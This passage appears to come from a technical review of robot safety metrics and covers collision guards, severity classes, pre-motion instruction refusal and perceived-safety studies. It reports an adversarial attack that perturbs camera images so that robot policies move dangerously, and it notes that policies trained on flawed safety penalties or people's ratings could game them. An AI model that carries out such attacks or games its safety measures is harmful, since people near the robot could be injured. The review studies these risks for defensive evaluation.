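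How contact is detected matters just as much. The simulator can flag a contact whenever an obstacle shortens a commanded step. Some researchers instead infer contact when the robot hardly moves after a command to go forward. A robot that slides along a wall keeps moving, so the second method misses the contact. The simulator's flag detected contact in 41.7 per cent of the ETP-R1 policy's successful runs with sliding, while the movement test detected it in only 6.4 per cent.

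Counting only contact-free successes can also reverse a ranking. With sliding, OmniNav had a success rate of 67.5 per cent and ETP-R1 had 64.6 per cent. But 56.8 per cent of OmniNav's successes included contact, so its contact-free success rate was about 29 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for ETP-R1.

### A collision guard for an unchanged policy

The same study adds a guard that checks each forward step using depth images and the robot's record of its movements. The guard blocks a step if the robot has already got stuck at the same position and heading, or if the step would leave less than 5 centimetres of clearance. It then turns the robot to the nearest direction that looks clear, tries one step and returns control to the policy.

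With blocking, the guard reduced the number of steps with a collision by 62 to 98 per cent across five policies and raised their success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding, success hardly changed, but contact-free successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. A test on ETP-R1 with blocking shows what each part contributes:

| Guard | Success (%) | Success without contact (%) | Collision steps per episode |
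|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 29.1 | 18.1 |
| Memory of stuck positions only | 57.6 | 29.1 | 4.4 |
| Depth check only | 52.9 | 39.2 | 13.2 |
| Both | 57.4 | 39.2 | 3.2 |
| Both replaced by perfect knowledge of obstacles | 62.6 | 61.3 | 0.2 |

The memory reduces collision steps the most, but it does not increase the number of successes without contact, because the robot has to hit an obstacle once before the guard can record it. That first hit is acceptable when a slow robot runs into a wall. Near a person, only the depth check would help, because the robot has to avoid even the first contact.

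Across the tested policies, between 49 and 62 per cent of the remaining collision steps happened during the guard's own escape movements, when the robot hit an edge that the depth image did not show. The guard deliberately lets some flagged steps through so that repeated false alarms do not trap the robot. The simulation contains no moving people and does not measure force, and the researchers have not tried the guard on a real robot.

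### Severity classes and deliberate attacks

The benchmarks so far mostly count whether a limit was broken. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, also rank violations by their potential harm, using three classes derived from ISO/TS 15066:

- A critical violation occurs when a robot holding a hazardous tool, such as a knife or welding torch, comes closer to a person than a set distance.
- A dangerous violation occurs when the end of the arm or an object in the scene moves faster than a set speed.
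- A risky violation occurs when the robot touches something it must not touch.

The classes are quick to compute from positions, speeds and contacts, but they rank the type of rule broken, not the injury that would follow. A knife held almost still just inside the distance limit is classed as critical, while a heavy pan swinging towards someone's face is classed only as dangerous. None of the three conditions uses the specification's limits on force and pressure. The distance condition also measures from the end of the arm, so it would miss a robot elbow close to the person.

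Huang and colleagues use the classes to measure deliberate attacks. They recorded more than 2,400 sequences of images and actions in nine scenarios, then slightly altered the camera images to make a policy move the robot unsafely. A second model breaks the attacker's goal into a target for each frame. Against two imitation-learning policies, ACT and Baku, the attack succeeded in 52 per cent of critical, 67 per cent of dangerous and 50 per cent of risky cases. They also demonstrated the attack on physical robots.

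These rates measure how often an attacker succeeds, not how often the policies would cause harm in normal use. They are another reason to give an evaluator its own sensors, because a laser scanner would still measure the true distance when an attacker has altered the camera images.

### Checking the instruction before the robot moves

A vision-language model can also accept or refuse an instruction before the robot starts. It has more time to decide than a contact monitor because the robot isn't moving yet. LIBERO-Safety tests this ability by showing a model a still image and an instruction and asking whether the action would be safe.

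Cui and colleagues tested two models designed for robots, without training them on the benchmark. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 per cent of openly harmful instructions, 40 per cent of those with a hidden physical hazard and 20 per cent of those that were dangerous only because of something in the scene. RynnBrain-CoP, which reasons about physical consequences before it answers, refused 56, 72 and 36 per cent respectively, so it still accepted nearly two-thirds of the instructions in the last group. Because a model that refused everything would have a refusal rate of 100 per cent, Cui and colleagues also compute an F1 score on a set that includes harmless instructions.

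Such a gate cannot replace a check on the robot's movement. "Bring me the cup" is a harmless instruction, but the arm may still hit someone's hand on the way, and the image is out of date as soon as the person moves.

### From imitation to reinforcement learning

LIBERO-Safety, ForesightSafety-VLA and ANNIE report violation rates for policies that copied demonstrations. These do not predict the rates for policies trained by reinforcement learning, which can discover movements that nobody demonstrated. Human-Robot Gym is more relevant to those policies because it also trains by reinforcement learning, with a shield in place.

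The measures apply however a robot learned, because they depend only on what it does. But if developers turn a measure into a penalty, a policy may exploit the measure's gaps, as with any other reward. For example, a navigation policy that lost reward only when it stopped moving, as in the movement test for collisions, could learn to scrape along walls without penalty. If the penalty came from a vision-language model's warnings, then at the error rates in TouchSafeBench the policy would often lose reward for harmless work close to a person, and could learn to avoid handovers altogether.

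LIBERO-Safety's demonstrations contain no collisions, so they are of limited use for training a safety critic or risk network. The guard from VLN-SAFE needs no training data, and it could run unchanged with a reinforcement-learning policy because it doesn't use the policy's internal scores. If the guard also ran during training, the policy might come to rely on it, as the policies trained with only a filter did in the CBF-RL experiments.

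## Scores compared with how safe people feel

Perceived safety is a person's own judgement of how safe they are near a robot, and it can differ widely from the physical risk. The cup-clearing arm could frighten the person by approaching quickly or without warning, even if it stops 10 centimetres from their hand and stays within every limit on force and distance.

Fright can also cause injuries, because a startled person may jerk a hand into the robot's arm or step back onto something. Kulić (2005), in *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, observed that some people flinched at rapid robot motion strongly enough to disturb their heartbeat recordings. Contact limits based on pain thresholds usually don't account for such movements, and motion forecasts are least reliable for them.

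### Measuring startle

In *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021), Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues measured how often people react involuntarily to an approaching robot arm. The 29 participants sat answering a quiz on a tablet while a Franka arm moved nearby. The arm then approached them, stopping between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two people coded the videos for signs of startle or surprise, which ranged from rapid blinks and raised eyebrows to freezing and evasive movements.

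The first approach, which nobody expected, caused far more reactions than later ones. The researchers left it out when they modelled how reactions depend on speed and distance, so their model describes people who already know the arm will approach. They used the model to derive a speed limit for each distance, intended to keep reactions below 15 per cent. The robot moves at the lowest of three speeds: the speed required for the task, this startle limit and the injury limit from the safe motion unit.

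They tested the limit on 11 people:

| Stopping distance from the tablet (cm) | Speed limit (m/s) | Approaches with a reaction, according to the two coders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.405 | 5 and 0 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 5 and 0 |
| 15 | 0.255 | 0 and 5 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 13 and 13 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 19 and 14 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 25 and 50 |

Kirschner and colleagues count five of the six distances as successes, although one coder's figure at 5 centimetres is above the target. At the closest distance, the arm ended about 4 centimetres from the person's fingertips. Slowing it to 3 centimetres per second did not solve the problem there, because people still reacted in a quarter to half of the approaches. The percentages overstate the physical danger, because a blink counts as a reaction just as a sudden trunk movement does.

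### A safety index with a personal parameter

Some people tolerate a close robot better than others. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, add a personal parameter, ρ, to a physical safety score for mobile robots. The score is

G = [(d − d_stop − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

with results outside the range from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest) set to the nearer end. Here d is the distance between robot and person, D_min is the smallest permitted distance and D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe. The example values are 0.46 and 3.7 metres, which come from research on how close people let others come. The stopping distance d_stop is v²/(2A), where v is the speed at which robot and person approach each other and A is the robot's maximum deceleration. If they are moving apart, the term changes sign and raises the score.

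Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 metre per second squared is 1.5 metres away and approaching at 0.75 metres per second. The expression in brackets is then 0.23, which is also the score when ρ is 1. A ρ of 2 lowers the score to 0.05 for a cautious person, and a ρ of 0.29 raises it to 0.66 for a tolerant one.

To fit ρ, the researchers ask a person to rate how safe they felt and compare the ratings with scores calculated from the robot's camera data. They choose the ρ that minimises

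Σ (rating − G(ρ))²

summed over the runs, with ratings and scores on the same scale. Someone whose ratings correspond to 0.66 in situations like the one above would get a ρ of about 0.29.

The parameter stretches or compresses the scale for each person but never changes the order of two situations. The model therefore cannot describe both a person who mainly fears speed and another who mainly fears closeness.

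### Bystanders and casualties

Pandey and colleagues tested the model in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 participants from the University of Georgia, mostly psychology and computer science students, with an average age of 20. A wheeled robot drove an 11-metre route to fetch a casualty and carry them away. Thirty-one participants played casualties, and 30 stood along the route as bystanders. Each did six runs, two at each of three settings: autonomous at 0.3 metres per second, autonomous at 0.75, and secretly under remote control at 0.5. The researchers fitted ρ afterwards, so it did not affect how the robot moved.

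| Average result | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety rating (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Rating of the stages of a run, first run at a setting (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| The same rating, second run | 4.30 | 4.11 |
| Fitted ρ | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Fitted score, first run | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Fitted score, second run | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The fitted score correlated with the overall rating at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, so it accounts for about 20 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. The paper's text describes the agreement as stronger for bystanders, but its table shows the opposite. Even this moderate agreement is overstated, because the researchers had fitted ρ to other ratings that the same people gave after the same runs. They did not report a test on new runs or the correlation with ρ fixed at 1, so the study does not show that the personal parameter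 improves the score.

They interpret the casualties' lower ρ as greater tolerance of closeness, but the casualties gave lower safety ratings than the bystanders. Their ρ was probably lower because the robot had to drive right up to them, which made the physical part of the score so low that only a small ρ could match a middling rating. If so, ρ partly reflects the person's role in the experiment, not only their character. Using ρ to control a robot could then bring it closer to the people who felt less safe. With the braking and approach speed from the example, a robot that kept every score above 0.5 would stay about 2.3 metres from the average bystander but come within about 1 metre of the average casualty.

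The fitted scores and the ratings also conflict for repeated runs. Casualties' fitted score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 on the second run, and the paper concludes from this that they felt less safe. But the ratings they gave rose from 3.58 to 4.11. When a model of perceived safety disagrees with people's own reports, the reports are better evidence.

People also differed within each role. Fitted values of ρ reached 2.87 among bystanders and 1.20 among casualties. A clustering program sorted the bystanders into five groups and the casualties into four, leaving one person in each role ungrouped. Pandey and colleagues suggest that a robot could adapt to these groups, but several had only two to four members, so a new sample could easily produce different ones. Feeling relaxed correlated with higher scores, at 0.69 for casualties and 0.38 for bystanders.

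### Kulić and Croft's danger index

Two decades earlier, Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft at the University of British Columbia built a danger score by hand, without fitting it to anyone's ratings. Kulić calculates it for the point on each robot link that is nearest the person, as a product of three factors:

danger index = f_D · f_V · f_I

- The distance factor is f_D = k · (1/s − 1/D_max)², where s is the gap to the person. The constant k makes the factor 1 at the minimum allowable distance D_min, and the factor is zero beyond D_max.
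- The speed factor is f_V = ((v − V_min) / (V_max − V_min))², where v is the speed of approach. V_min is slightly negative, so the factor reaches zero only when the robot is moving away.
- The inertia factor is f_I = I / I_max, the effective inertia at that point divided by the largest safe value.

For example, D_min could be 0.2 metres, D_max 1 metre, V_min −0.2 metres per second and V_max 1 metre per second. An arm 25 centimetres away, approaching at 1 metre per second with 80 per cent of the permitted inertia, would then have distance, velocity and inertia factors of 0.56, 1 and 0.8, giving a score of 0.56 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.45. In the simulations, a score above 0.3 triggered a virtual force that pushed the robot away. If the arm slowed to 0.6 metres per second at the same distance and inertia, its score would fall to 0.20, which is too low to trigger the force.

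Kulić multiplied the index's factors because danger requires closeness, approach and inertia together. If she had added them, a heavy arm on the far side of the room could have triggered needless evasion. The index has no term for a sharp tool, the body part at risk or the chance of trapping a hand. She also set the inertia factor to 1 when she tested the evasive controller, so those tests did not evaluate that factor.

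*Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) objects that the speed factor only partly accounts for direction. This seems overstated, since Kulić's thesis measures speed along the line between robot and person. The 2025 paper proposes replacing the factor with a weighted sum, three quarters speed and one quarter direction, so an arm retreating at full speed still gets a high danger score. That is hard to justify as a collision measure, though it may be closer to how people react to fast machines.

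### How people responded to the safer paths

A second version of the score helps the robot plan its path in advance. Kulić and Croft explain in *Safe motion planning for human-robot interaction* that speeds are not yet known at that stage, so this version uses only the robot's inertia and the distance between its centre of mass and the person's. The planner tends to select postures in which the arm is folded and most of its mass is far from the person.

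Kulić tested this planner on 36 people aged 19 to 56. Each sat facing a robot arm that carried out 12 movements in random order, one for each combination of two tasks, two planners and three speeds. One planner used the danger score, and the other was conventional and only avoided obstacles. After each movement, participants rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5.

People reported feeling calmer, less anxious and less surprised with the safer paths. The effect was statistically significant but small. The average difference in anxiety, calculated from the published analysis, was about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The choice of planner accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in anxiety, while the speed of the movement accounted for about 42 per cent.

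The safer paths also took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long at the same speed setting. The test cannot show whether people felt calmer because of the arm's posture and distance or because of some other difference in the movement. It compared two planners without checking whether anxiety ratings rose with the danger index, so it gives no measure of agreement to compare with Pandey and colleagues' correlations.

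Sensors recorded heart activity, skin conductance and the activity of the muscle used for frowning. A program used the first two to estimate arousal, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with reported anxiety. When people reported a strong reaction, the program rated it high in 69 per cent of cases and never low. But it rated only 4 of 104 weak reactions as weak. A robot that slowed down whenever the estimate was elevated would therefore often slow down for someone who felt calm. The frowning muscle seldom responded while the robot moved and was more active when people were thinking about their ratings.

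### Warning signs and trust in humanoids

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes a score for humanoids that rises as warning signs accumulate. Such signs, or precursors, include a slipping foot, an unsteady grip, a blocked camera view and a person reaching in quickly. The estimated probability of an accident is

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

where m is the number of different kinds of precursor within a short time and q is the total number of precursors. The constants a, b and c are 1.6, 2 and 1.2. Trust is defined as 1 − P. The word here means the robot's confidence in its own stability, and nobody asks a person whether they trust the robot.

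In the worked case, a humanoid is about to fall onto someone:

| Time (s) | New precursor | Accident probability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Foot slips slightly | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.48 | Torso rotates sharply | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1.12 | Centre of mass moves too far sideways | 0.81 | 0.19 |

When trust falls below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, extends its arms, stiffens its contact with the ground and locks its balance. In this example, it intervenes only once its centre of mass has passed the stability margin, when cancelling a step could itself make the robot fall.

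The formula also treats all precursors alike, however severe they are. If m stays at 1, P cannot exceed 0.17, so a robot whose foot slips repeatedly would keep a trust value of at least 0.83.

Wen based the proposal on 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. Two coders identified 241 precursors in these events. Falls onto a person were the most common type of accident, with 18 cases, and startle reactions accounted for 8. About 73 per cent of the accidents had at least two overlapping precursors within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. But the sample includes only events in which something went wrong, so it does not show how often the same precursors appear without anything going wrong. P is therefore a warning score, not a measured probability. The fall was a simulation, and Wen claims no experimental validation.

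### Ratings as evidence of comfort and of physical safety

People's ratings are direct evidence of comfort, since each person is the best judge of whether an approach was unpleasant for them. Their main weakness is that they may not apply to other people or settings. For example, students who volunteer to ride on a robot may respond differently from a frail patient at home.

Ratings are much weaker as a test of physical safety. In the startle experiment, hardly anyone reacted to an arm that approached to 15 centimetres at 0.255 metres per second. But an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms moving at that speed would exceed the force limit for a trapped hand. People cannot see the arm's effective mass or a fault in its brakes, and a fault that appears once in a thousand runs would rarely show up in the six runs each student experienced.

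Familiarity can also raise ratings while the danger stays the same. The casualties felt safer on the second run, although the robot had not changed. A policy rewarded for high ratings could learn to move in ways that look reassuring, regardless of how hard it might hit someone.

Experiments cannot easily close this gap, because researchers are not allowed to expose volunteers to a really dangerous robot. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (2025) presents a questionnaire that includes items on how exposed people were to injury and how severe it might have been. In one of its experiments, the researchers told participants that they would be in no danger and never put the walking robot on a collision course with them. The answers can show which behaviour seems more threatening, but not whether people would notice a real threat.

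Startle reactions are more relevant to physical safety than ratings because they include movements that could lead to a collision. Kirschner and colleagues' rule of using the lowest of the three speeds works well for both physical safety and how safe people feel, because it lets the robot slow down for a nervous person without ever letting it exceed the injury limit.
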